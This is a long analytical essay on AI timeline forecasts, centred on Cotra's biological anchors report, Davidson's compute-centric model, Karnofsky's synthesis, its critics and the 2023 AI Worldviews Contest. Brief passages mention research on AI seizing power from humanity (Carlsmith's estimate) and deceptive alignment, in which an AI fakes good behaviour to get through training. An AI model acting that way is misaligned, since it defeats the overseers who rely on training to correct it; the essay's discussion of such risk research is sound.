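2. Bigger networks need more examples to learn from. Cotra estimated from published experiments that the number of examples grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, which gives about 10¹³ examples.
3. Suppose the network has to act for H seconds before it gets any feedback. Each example then costs 10¹⁶ × H FLOP, and the whole training run costs 10²⁹ × H.

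Cotra's own distributions centre on about 10³⁰ × H. Shah suspected the results differed because she combined whole distributions, while he had multiplied medians.

Cotra called H the effective horizon length, and it is the largest source of uncertainty in her estimate. A language model that predicts the next word learns almost at once whether it was right, so H is about a second. A StarCraft program may have to play for ten minutes to find out whether it won. By evolution's standard, an animal has to live for years before it is clear whether it reproduced. (These are "subjective" seconds: one is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in a second.)

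It isn't obvious where scientific research falls on this scale. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky gave the example of writing an essay. A model could practise writing whole essays, which is slow, or it could practise adding one good sentence to an unfinished essay and then repeat that until the essay is done. If research breaks up into small steps like this, H is short and training takes little compute.

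Cotra considered short horizons (up to 17 minutes), medium ones (17 minutes to 12 days) and long ones (12 days to 32 years). On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 30 seconds, nine hours and one year. Multiplying these midpoints, in seconds, by 10³⁰ gives 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP, close to the medians she used.

### Six anchors and their weights

The three horizons give three anchors. Cotra added three more that depend less on how today's neural networks behave.

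The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs by age 30, a figure Davidson also used. This is only about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Cotra told one commenter that an early version of her model had used this number unadjusted, but that she had since multiplied it by about 1,000 because the lower number seemed much less likely.

The evolution anchor is 10⁴¹ FLOP, a figure Davidson also borrowed. It multiplies three rough estimates: animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, about 10²⁰ of them are alive at a time, and each performs about 10⁵ FLOP per second on average, roughly as much as a nematode worm.

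For the genome anchor, Cotra imagined a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. It would resemble a compact set of instructions for growing a brain. It would need a horizon of years because natural selection acts on a genome's effects over a lifetime.

The table lists all six, along with her assumptions about how fast algorithms would improve for each and by how much in total.

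| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Need halves every | Limit on savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
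| None of these is enough | – | 10% | – | – |

(Epoch AI published a visual explainer in 2022 that swaps the weights of the short and long horizons. Cotra's own comments confirm the ones shown here.)

The last row gives the probability that all six anchors are too low. Cotra reduced it gradually from 10% in 2020 to 3% in 2100, to allow for breakthroughs, and divided the difference among the anchors. Keeping it at 10% would have lowered the chance of TAI by 2100 from about 80% to about 70%.

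Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise and drew nearly all the criticism. She first tried equal weights, which gave a similar median but quite different probabilities for the next five or ten years. She then gave less weight to the lifetime anchor, because models had always needed more practice than people to learn a task, and to the genome anchor, because nobody built models that way.

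She also reduced the probability of very cheap training runs within every anchor. If a transformative model cost only $1 million to train, she reasoned, somebody would almost certainly have trained one already. She drew no conclusion from the fact that nobody had trained one for $30 billion, and she scaled the reduction between those two costs. She guessed that without this adjustment her dates would have been at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten. People with short timelines complained that the adjustment ruled out their view in advance, and she agreed that it "sort of" did.

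Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thought the adjustment was one-sided. In a comment on the draft, he agreed that the deep learning boom was smaller than one would expect if TAI were just one factor of ten away. But he argued that it was also much bigger than one would expect if TAI were fifteen factors of ten away, so the high-compute end should be given less probability too. Cotra replied that she had already done this by giving the long-horizon and evolution anchors low weights.

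### Three trends that close the gap

The first trend is algorithmic progress. In the ImageNet result that Davidson also used, the computation needed halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two or three years for most anchors, because researchers work directly on reducing the computation ImageNet needs, and nobody could yet do that for a transformative model. Her limits on the total reduction were guesses, for which she said she had "basically nothing to go on".

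The price of computation also falls. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and Cotra assumed that this amount would double every 2.5 years. According to Astral Codex Ten, she acknowledged that the recent doubling time was longer, at three to four years, but had heard good things about upcoming chips. To estimate where the trend would end, she noted that hardware had improved by twelve orders of magnitude in 75 years and guessed that it would improve by six more in the next 80.

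Spending on the largest training run rises fastest at first. The most expensive published run, AlphaStar's, had cost about $1 million. Cotra expected spending to reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. She based this ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, from which she inferred that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years. Since TAI would be worth more, she allowed 1% a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP. She assumed that a fifth of this, or 1% of GDP, would pay for the final training run.

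Shah thought these were closer to upper limits than to predictions. If the whole project costs ten times as much as the final run, a $1 billion run means a $10 billion project, about 40% of Google's annual research and development spending at the time.

### The medium-horizon anchor, year by year

The medium-horizon anchor matters most for the median. The three anchors that require less computation have a combined weight of 35%, and the two that require more, plus the "none" option, also total 35%. The overall median therefore falls near the middle of the medium-horizon anchor's distribution, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. At 2020 prices, that would have cost about $300 quadrillion.

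The table applies Cotra's rates in their simplest form, with each trend running at a constant pace until it reaches its limit. The largest economy starts at $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year.

| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP affordable | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10³³ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 13 million-fold |
| 2030 | 9 × 10³² | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5.7 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 100,000-fold |
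| 2035 | 1.7 × 10³² | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 800-fold |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $181 billion | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 6.5-fold |
| 2045 | 3 × 10³¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $440 billion | 4.5 × 10³¹ | none |

Algorithmic progress reaches its thousandfold limit in 2040, and spending reaches 1% of GDP about two years later. After that, only cheaper hardware and economic growth can close the remaining gap, and the run becomes affordable in 2044. In Cotra's model, the algorithm and hardware trends flatten gradually instead of stopping at a limit, so the run becomes affordable some years later.

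It made Alexander nervous that the anchors differ by many factors of ten, yet four of the six gave dates within twenty years of 2050. The table also helps explain this. While all three trends continue, they close the gap by a factor of ten every 2.4 years. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of ten million, but at that pace this adds only about 17 years. So the agreement between the dates comes more from the assumed speed of the trends than from any similarity between the anchors.

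### What the model gives for 2036, 2050 and 2100

Epoch AI read the final distribution as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052 in the version Shah summarised and 2053 in the one Cotra quoted to Filan. Karnofsky rounded up and wrote that the chance was about 50% by 2055.

The best-guess spreadsheet gives 18% for 2036, the number quoted in the red-team review, while Cotra put her own estimate at roughly 15%. The spreadsheet estimates when someone could afford the training run, but TAI could arrive later than that. Developers would also need suitable data and training environments, and regulation or a slump in research could delay them. Cotra expected such obstacles to make her near-term probabilities too high. She expected her probabilities for later decades to be too low, because researchers would have had time to find cheaper ways to build TAI. She guessed that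 the two errors roughly cancelled out around the median, so she was content to round it to 2050.

Cotra also published a conservative and an aggressive set of inputs, which produce the red-team review's range of 2% to 45% by 2036. The conservative inputs give a median of 2090 (2080 in Shah's summary of the first draft), and the aggressive inputs give 2040. Much of the difference comes from how she weights the anchors. The short-horizon and lifetime anchors together get 25% of the weight in her best guess and 50% in the aggressive version.

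People disagree about whether such a wide distribution is informative. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) praised the report but argued that an estimate spread over more than 20 factors of ten shouldn't reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. But Cotra told Filan that the exercise had narrowed her own range to something more like 10 to 80 years, whereas guesses based on how impressive AI looks could justify anything from one year to a thousand.

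### Which way the judgement calls pushed

Several choices moved the forecast later. The reduction for cheap training runs had the largest effect, which Cotra estimated at five to ten years. The evolution anchor contributes very little probability before 2100, because it needs 10³⁶ FLOP even after a 100,000-fold saving from algorithms, and the model's largest budget in 2100 buys only a few times 10³⁵. Karnofsky considered this anchor very conservative because machine learning progresses much faster than natural selection.

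Long horizons also pushed the date back. Shah argued that they were too long even for scientific research. A scientist who works 40 hours a week and needs a whole year to produce one data point spends 2,000 hours on it, or about 7 million seconds, which is near the bottom of a range that extends to a billion seconds. Karnofsky and some of the report's technical reviewers also thought the treatment of horizons erred on the conservative side.

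Slower algorithmic progress matters less than one might think. In the simple calculation above, replacing the two-year halving time with ImageNet's 16 months changes nothing, because algorithms reach the thousandfold limit by 2040 either way. Removing the limit as well brings the crossing forward from 2044 to 2039. In the full model, Cotra found that having no algorithmic progress at all would cut the chance by 2036 from about 20% to 12%. (Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) found that effective compute had grown faster than she assumed, and she moved her own median to 2040 in 2022.)

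Other choices moved the forecast earlier. The report treats computation as the main bottleneck, so TAI follows soon after someone can pay for the training run, even if nobody has worked out how to give a model millions of attempts at something like running a laboratory. The report also assumed that the price of computation would fall faster than it recently had. If the price instead halves every 3.5 years, close to the recent pace, the crossing in the simple calculation moves from 2044 to 2052. And 1% of GDP is a lot to spend on one training run, although Cotra said that some critics thought it far too low for something as valuable as TAI.

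Her adjustments therefore didn't all favour one answer. The one she made most openly by hand lowered the probability that a training run using little compute would be enough for transformative AI, which made short timelines less likely.

### Does the forecast depend on Moore's law?

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the result depends mostly on an assumption about Moore's law, the long-running tendency of computer hardware to become cheaper and more powerful, and less on the biology. He varied how far the trend would continue. With no further improvement, the model's probability of TAI was 34%. A roughly thousandfold improvement raised it to 52%, and a further improvement of roughly ten-thousandfold raised it to 78%.

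One person replied that anyone should expect these numbers from the model. Cotra spread her probability over about 20 factors of ten in training compute, so making three more of them affordable adds about 15 percentage points, whether through better chips, better algorithms or more money. The same person thought it an exaggeration to call Moore's law the most important variable.

The worked example supports the reply for the median but not for the end of the century. Between 2020 and 2044, spending on the largest training run grows from a few million dollars to over $400 billion, a factor of about 100,000, while algorithms and hardware each contribute a factor of about 1,000. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy and algorithms stop improving, so nearly all further progress comes from hardware. The 80% figure for 2100 therefore depends heavily on Cotra's guess that hardware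 would improve by another factor of a million.

That guess could be too high. A commenter under *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. At those rates, a factory that cost $17 billion in 2020 would cost the world's entire annual output by about 2080. The trend has to break before then, though 2080 is well after Cotra's median.

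Yudkowsky objected more fundamentally to using the brain's computation to predict AI at all. He compared it to noting that a brain runs on 20 watts and concluding that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that we don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first AGI will, so it would be a coincidence if both used a similar amount. Karnofsky replied that he would take the power comparison seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, and if AI had started to match insects at about the power that insects use. He thought both conditions held for computation. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he also wrote that most of the critique targeted assumptions about how people will develop TAI that Cotra explicitly hadn't made. He preferred to treat her estimates as rough bounds, as he argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not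 pinpointing, AI timelines*.

Filan raised the related problem that someone in 1960 could have estimated the brain's computation and got the same answer, even though the algorithms of the time were far worse and would have needed much more computation. Cotra agreed that the method was "kind of timeless". She made the distribution for model size so wide that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would barely change it. That allows for an error of about a decade, but if algorithms improve much faster than she expected, the forecast date will still be too late.

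### Other people's inputs

Cotra released the spreadsheet so that others could enter their own numbers. Shah dropped the genome anchor, moved weight from long horizons to short and medium ones, and lowered the spending forecast, which gave him a median of about 2055. Alexander cut maximum spending to 0.1% of GDP, slowed hardware and economic growth, and gave the lifetime anchor more weight. Even though he also assumed faster algorithmic progress, his median was about 2065.

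Reinterpreting one anchor could move the date much further. One commenter thought Cotra was wrong to treat the genome like the parameters that training adjusts. He thought it was more like the handful of settings that engineers choose before training, and that they might need only 10 to 100 full-length attempts to get those settings right. TAI would then take only 10 to 100 times as much compute as the lifetime anchor. Another participant estimated from the report's charts that this would give a 50% chance of TAI by around 2035.

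Kokotajlo's changes had a similar effect. He had called the report the best thing anyone had written on timelines and thought everyone should start from some version of it. He liked that it assumed little, so someone who thought data was the real bottleneck could enter a forecast for data instead. His main disagreement was that the distribution for C should sit much lower. In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he recalled changing each parameter in the spreadsheet to what he thought was more accurate and getting a median of about 2030.

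Yudkowsky took it as evidence against the method that the same framework could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well. Why not admit, he asked, that people start with an intuition and then look for parameters they like? Kokotajlo didn't think that had happened. He remembered his intuitions shifting as he played with the model, though he found it hard to be sure. He readily agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said that his own still played a central role. He saw a model as a way to spell out his intuitions, refine them and sometimes change them.

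Another participant defended the framework by comparing it to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several uncertain factors. Frank Drake's original inputs gave estimates from a thousand to a hundred million, but that doesn't make the equation wrong. Likewise, Cotra's formula could be sound even if her inputs are badly off, and the natural response is to correct the inputs, as Kokotajlo tried to do.

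Kokotajlo was recalling what influenced him several years earlier, so we can't tell from his account which came first. But his rerun shows that the framework does little to constrain the answer. A researcher who wanted a median around 2030 could have got one from the same spreadsheet by changing the inputs, while Cotra's inputs put the median more than twenty years later.

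## How do these numbers compare with the institution's other forecasts and with outside ones?

Citing only Cotra's 2050 and Davidson's 8% in Open Philanthropy's defence would leave out everything else it published, including a synthesis by Karnofsky, two studies of economic growth, a report on AI risk that needed a date as an input, and a later model by Davidson with a median of 2043. None of these gave a date within 15 years of its publication, so none was short. Cotra's median of about 2050 was typical of the organisation's forecasts, but Davidson's 8% by 2036 was low even among them.

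All the figures in this comparison are history. People made these forecasts between 2016 and 2023, and many have since changed their minds.

### Karnofsky's synthesis

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He defined the term more loosely than Cotra, as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", and had in mind systems that could do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

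Karnofsky drew on nine pieces of work and sorted them by their role in his argument. He used only two as direct estimates of the date. One was a survey of AI researchers, which he read as giving about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. The other was Cotra's report, which relied on Carlsmith's study of the brain. He listed Davidson's estimates (8% by 2036, 13% by 2060, 20% by 2100) under a separate heading, "burden of proof", along with the growth studies, a history of past AI predictions, and two essays on whether this could be the most important century in history. These bear on how surprising it would be for transformative AI to arrive this century. Karnofsky concluded from Davidson's estimates that nobody should be too surprised if it came soon.

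Karnofsky used the 8% prior to argue for a substantial probability of AGI by 2036, even though the figure itself looks sceptical. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of AGI by 2036 would raise a probability of 8% to 21%, but would raise one of 0.1% only to 0.3%. With a prior of 8%, ordinary evidence can easily produce a substantial probability, and Karnofsky thought such evidence existed.

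### Does the synthesis follow from its sources?

Vasco Grilo and a co-author checked this in 2022 in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, written as part of a volunteer exercise in criticising influential work. They found that only three of the nine pieces gave probabilities for particular years: the survey, Cotra's report and Davidson's. Their reading of the three was close to Karnofsky's. The largest difference was over the survey, which they read as giving 25% by 2036 and he read as giving 20%.

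They then fitted a curve to each source's figures for 2036 and 2100 and averaged the curves. This gave 19% by 2036, about 40% by 2060 and 74% by 2100. The 2060 figure is lower than Karnofsky's 50%, mostly because of the curve-fitting. The curve for Cotra's report reaches only 40% by 2060, although her spreadsheet passes 50% in 2053. Averaging the sources' actual figures for 2060, using the reviewers' weights, gives about 50%.

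The weights are more questionable. The reviewers gave narrower curves more weight, which came to 65% for Cotra, 30% for the survey and 5% for Davidson. This rule is sensible for combining measurements of the same length, where a wide spread indicates a poor ruler. But Davidson left about 80% of his probability for after 2100 or never, so his curve is bound to be very wide and the rule almost excludes it. With equal weights, the three sources average about 17% by 2036, 39% by 2060 and 56% by 2100.

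Karnofsky's forecast therefore follows from his sources only if one mostly sets aside the most pessimistic of them, Davidson's. That is defensible, because Davidson meant his number only as a prior, and Karnofsky had looked at the state of AI. Karnofsky had also written that his best guesses were similar to Cotra's. But he didn't say how he had combined the sources, and the reviewers recommended that he publish his weights.

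They also found that six of the nine pieces came from Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's own institution. He had partly acknowledged this by telling readers that many of the reports were Open Philanthropy's and that he was its co-chief executive. They suggested adding other surveys and public forecasts, and wondered whether language barriers had hidden relevant research from China.

For the near term, the in-house work pushed the forecast later, which makes the six out of nine less damaging. The outside survey gave the highest probability for 2036, at 20 to 25%, compared with 18% from Cotra and 8% from Davidson. However, Karnofsky's table used the version of the survey question that produced earlier dates. He noted that a minority of respondents, who were asked with slightly different wording, gave much later dates. If he had averaged the two versions, the survey's forecast would have been considerably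 later.

The reviewers considered the experts who reviewed Open Philanthropy's reports credible, but two of the six reports had no review of their own. One of those two, on past AI predictions, concluded that people commonly exaggerate how much hype there was about AI between 1956 and 1973. This matters because a long record of hype would be a reason to expect later dates.

Some reports also had less independent outside reviewers than others. Davidson's two 2021 reports went to academic philosophers, economists and a computer scientist, among others. Cotra's report, which had the most influence on Karnofsky's median, had seven reviewers. They included Shah, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind; a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-term prospects; and Marius Hobbhahn, whose safety research was funded by the Long-Term Future Fund. Several of the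 reviewers therefore came from the same small community as Cotra.

### Two studies of economic growth

David Roodman, another Open Philanthropy researcher, modelled the long-run history of the world economy and projected it forward. Karnofsky summarised the result as implying "explosive growth", meaning more than 30% a year, by some time between 2043 and 2065.

A projection can reach growth of 30% a year without assuming anything about AI, because growth has sped up over the long run. If the economy first doubles in 25 years and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 25/(1 − 0.8) = 125 years. No economy can really grow like that, but growth on such a curve must pass 30% a year before the 125 years are up.

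The target is close to Cotra's 20 to 30% a year. Her median falls inside Roodman's range, and he used none of her biological estimates, so the agreement modestly supports a date around the middle of the century. The support is only modest because the idea fits the recent history of rich countries poorly. Their growth has stayed near 2% a year since 1900, according to Open Philanthropy. Roodman's study was also the other report without its own outside review, although economists reviewed Davidson's growth report, which used much of the same analysis.

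In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson asked whether growth above 30% by 2100 was so far outside normal experience that one should reject any forecast that implied it. He found it plausible that AI able to replace workers in most jobs could raise growth about tenfold, and concluded that economics gave no good reason to rule out transformative AI this century. He gave no median date for its arrival. He published his exchanges with the sceptical economists among his reviewers. The report removes an objection to forecasts like Cotra's, but its conclusions are also consistent with transformative AI arriving as late as 2090.

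### Carlsmith's premise

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimated a roughly 5% chance that AI systems would seize power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. He reached this figure by multiplying the probabilities of six steps leading to that outcome. He gave a 65% chance to the first step, that by 2070 people would be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI with advanced abilities that could plan and understand its own situation.

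That is close to what Cotra's forecast implied, since a straight line between her 50% for 2053 and her 80% for 2100 passes through 61% in 2070. Carlsmith's date also affected his conclusion less than one might expect. If he had been certain that such systems would be feasible by 2070, his total would have risen only from 5% to 8%. If he had used something like Davidson's prior, around 15% by 2070, it would have fallen to about 1%.

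In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky argued that the 5% was far too low. He blamed the method of multiplying the probabilities of many stages, which he thinks reliably produces a small number for anything. He accused the institution of too little alarm over both this estimate and Cotra's median.

### The model that gave 2043

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) had the earliest median of any Open Philanthropy timeline report. It started from Cotra's framework and kept her distribution for the computation needed for training, but its median for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 in her spreadsheet.

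The ten years come from how quickly the world gets there. Cotra had algorithms and hardware improving at rates that she set in advance. Davidson made those rates depend on how much research people do, and then let AI do some of the research. He worked with effective compute, which is the computation in the largest training run multiplied by the gains from better algorithms:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

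Once AI can do part of the work of chip designers and AI researchers, the first two factors grow faster, which produces AI that can do more of the work. AI also enlarges the economy, so there is more money to spend. Davidson allowed a higher maximum budget for a training run than Cotra had, and considered the possibility that developers could automate everything sooner by using enormous amounts of computing power to run systems somewhat short of AGI.

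He mainly estimated how long it would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. He guessed that a system able to perform all the tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to perform a fifth. If only humans do the research, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years. With AI helping, his best-guess inputs gave about five years. When he drew the inputs at random from ranges he considered plausible, the median was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years.

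A median of 2043 was 20 years away in 2023, so even this forecast was not short, but it did correct the organisation's best-known number toward earlier dates. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought Cotra's timelines had been too long mainly because she left out the help AI would give before it became transformative, and he credited Davidson's report with pointing this out.

The timing is relevant to whether anyone picked the forecasts selectively. An engineer on the project recalled that the basic model was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, three months after Karnofsky's synthesis. So for about a year, Open Philanthropy had an unfinished model whose logic led to earlier dates than any of its published reports did. Readers in 2022 could have thought the institution's timelines were more conservative than its newest research suggested.

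But Open Philanthropy did not hide forecasts of earlier dates. Cotra published a revised forecast in 2022. Convergence Analysis gives her probabilities as 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Open Philanthropy included that revision in its 2024 guide to its staff's writing, where it listed five main reports under timelines. Two of those reports, on the brain and on growth, give no date for AI. The medians of the other three are about 2050, 2043 and some time after 2100. Someone who picked reports from that list at random would be as likely to get a very late date as an early one.

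### The AI Worldviews Contest

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that might change its staff's minds. Each essay had to address either the chance of AGI by January 2043 or the chance that humanity would lose control of AGI and suffer an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

In its announcement, Open Philanthropy disclosed that the judges' own probabilities for AGI by 2043 ran from about 10% to about 45%. The reports have a similar spread: Davidson's prior gives roughly 10% for 2043, and a straight line through Cotra's 2020 figures gives about a third. Even the highest judge's estimate was below the 50% from Davidson's new model. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argued for a 47% chance of transformative AI by the same year, slightly above the highest judge's estimate. Epoch isn't a fully independent comparison,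 since people there had coded Davidson's model.

All six winning essays challenged the institution from the sceptical side:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow (first prize) argued that financial markets did not expect AGI within 30 years.
- Quintin Pope (first prize) argued that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in an AI's abilities that its safety training fails to keep up with.
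- David Wheaton (second prize) put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI fakes good behaviour to get through training, below 1% by default.
- Zach Freitas-Groff (second prize) estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe from the record of comparable events.
- Michael Cohen (third prize) argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe.
- Alex Bates (third prize) argued that taking proper account of uncertainty lowers the estimated risk.

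Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay himself, was surprised that five of the six were about risk rather than dates. Only the essay on markets made a case for later timelines. Its reasoning was that people who expect to be very rich or dead within 30 years have less reason to save, so if investors expected AGI, they would save less and long-term interest rates would rise. Rates were low, so either the markets were wrong or AGI was not close.

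This prize puzzled several readers. One thought investors were already obviously ignoring AGI, because otherwise AI companies' shares would have been far more expensive. Matthew Barnett saw value in testing something that seemed obvious, but he doubted the prediction because investors who expected huge returns or much longer lives might save *more*, which would push rates down.

Sanders defended the general approach because people with money at stake have a reason to be right. In his own essay, he had reasoned that a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the value from doubling a $100 trillion world economy for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion to an AI company, yet nobody was investing on anything like that scale. He took this as evidence that insiders didn't expect AGI soon either.

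The contest's organiser, Schukraft (2023), replied to a reader of *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their views, so it was natural for the winners to be more sceptical of AI risk than the staff were. A less charitable reading, which came up again under Yudkowsky's post, is that a respectable institution will always find it easier to reward people who call it too alarmed than people who call it too calm.

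Schukraft's explanation is incomplete, because a challenge can argue for longer or shorter timelines. A judge who gave AGI a 10% chance by 2043 could raise that estimate much further than lower it. At least one entrant, Hobbhahn, who had reviewed Cotra's report, submitted an essay on disagreements with it that lead to *shorter* timelines, but it didn't win. In any case, the prizes are weak evidence about what the judges believed. Two thirds of the marks were for how far an essay changed a judge's mind, yet Schukraft said afterwards that the winners hadn't collectively moved the judges' views very much.

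Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000, outside the contest, to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record in short-range forecasting) had predicted much slower AI progress in the tournament than AI specialists had. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. This award is more directly relevant to timelines than five of the six contest prizes.

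David Thorstad objected, in a comment on *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro 2023), that every judge worked for Open Philanthropy, whereas a foundation would normally put one or two of its own people on such a panel and fill the rest with outside experts. He thought like-minded judges were likely to confirm what they already believed. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink, and expected most entries to come from people with the same basic worldview as the staff. He kept the panel internal because the contest was meant to change the staff's minds, and an outsider couldn't easily judge what would do that. Because entries had to persuade the people who controlled the grants, the contest was useful to Open Philanthropy but a poor test of whether its views were right.

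### What other people were forecasting

Whether 2050 was a modest forecast in 2020 depends on what others were predicting. Convergence Analysis collected results from surveys by AI Impacts, by Gruetzemacher and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, and from the superforecasters' tournament. The red-team review recorded the medians on Metaculus, a website where users forecast future events. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant described a 2017 exercise in which he had asked eight staff of the Future of Humanity Institute to each draw a curve for when they expected AGI. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079.

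The table stops in 2022 because ChatGPT changed many forecasts. For example, the researchers' median forecast date was 13 years earlier in AI Impacts' 2023 survey than in its 2022 survey.

| Made in | Forecaster | Event | Near-term chance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 20–25% by 2036 | 2061 |
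| 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute staff | AGI | – | 2034 |
| 2018 | Experts (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | AI does 99% of paid tasks as well as humans | – | 2068 |
| 2019 | Experts (Zhang and colleagues) | AI does 90% of economically relevant tasks as well as humans | – | 2060 |
| **2020** | **Cotra** | Software able to speed up economic growth about tenfold | 18% by 2036 | 2050 |
| **2021** | **Davidson** | Programs do virtually any cognitive task at no more than human cost | 8% by 2036 | After 2100 |
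| **September 2021** | **Karnofsky** | AI that brings a qualitatively different future | Over 10% by 2036 | 2060 |
| September 2021 | Metaculus users | AGI, judged by a list of criteria | – | 2055 |
| May 2022 | Metaculus users | AGI, judged by a list of criteria | – | 2040 |
| 2022 | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Same as in 2016 | 10% by 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | AI specialists in the tournament | The philosopher Nick Bostrom believes AGI exists | 9% by 2030 | Soon after 2050 |
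| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | The philosopher Nick Bostrom believes AGI exists | 1% by 2030 | Between 2050 and 2100 |

The events differ, but that doesn't explain the dates. The 2018 and 2019 surveys covered slightly easier goals than the AI Impacts surveys did, so their medians should have been earlier, but they were about the same or later. A change of wording moved the medians in the AI Impacts surveys so far that differences of ten years between rows of the table mean little.

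Cotra's median was 16 years later than the middle forecast of the Future of Humanity Institute staff, but 10 to 18 years earlier than the dates from the table's four surveys of researchers and other experts. An older poll of 550 experts in 2012 and 2013 had a median of 2040, so her date was well within the range that experts had given over the previous decade. Her 18% chance for 2036 was slightly below the 2016 survey's.

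Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by 2036 was low by almost any standard, but the superforecasters roughly matched it. A straight line between their 1% for 2030 and their 21% for 2050 gives about 7% by 2036. Their forecasts for 2100 were much further apart, with the superforecasters giving AGI a 75% chance by then and Davidson 20%. Unlike Davidson, the superforecasters could use what they knew about existing AI systems.

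Karnofsky's median was almost identical to the researchers', but he had little confidence in them as forecasters. He suspected that they hadn't thought very hard about the question, and compared relying on them alone to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. If he was right, their agreement adds little to the case for his dates.

The other comparisons deserve more weight when the forecasters were more independent of Open Philanthropy. Staff of the Future of Humanity Institute belonged to the same intellectual community as Open Philanthropy, and Metaculus users in 2021 could read Cotra's report before forecasting. The superforecasters were probably the least influenced by her, and their median was later than hers. But the Forecasting Research Institute itself cautions that superforecasters have no track record on questions that take decades to resolve.

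The red-team reviewers used the Metaculus figure to argue that Karnofsky's article was more likely to lengthen other people's timelines than to shorten them, though they conceded that his dates were probably earlier than most citizens'. When he published, his median was 2060 and the Metaculus median was 2055. His was also later than the forecasts of the three public figures the site listed for comparison, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky. Less than nine months later, and half a year before ChatGPT, the Metaculus median had moved to 2040. Karnofsky's median was then 20 years later than the site's. Cotra's original 2050 had been five years earlier than the Metaculus median and was now ten years later.

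## What did the authors and their colleagues expect before the models were built?

The charge of bias depends partly on what people at Open Philanthropy expected before Cotra and Davidson built their models, because a model can only confirm a belief that somebody already held. The best evidence is a long post Karnofsky wrote in 2016. Cotra and Davidson seem to have published no forecasts before their reports. For nearly everyone else, the only evidence is recollections, most of them from a single online discussion in December 2025. These recollections suggest that many people around the organisation expected AGI earlier than Cotra's report implied.

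### Karnofsky's claim in 2016

Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, when Open Philanthropy was about to make AI risk a major priority. He was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

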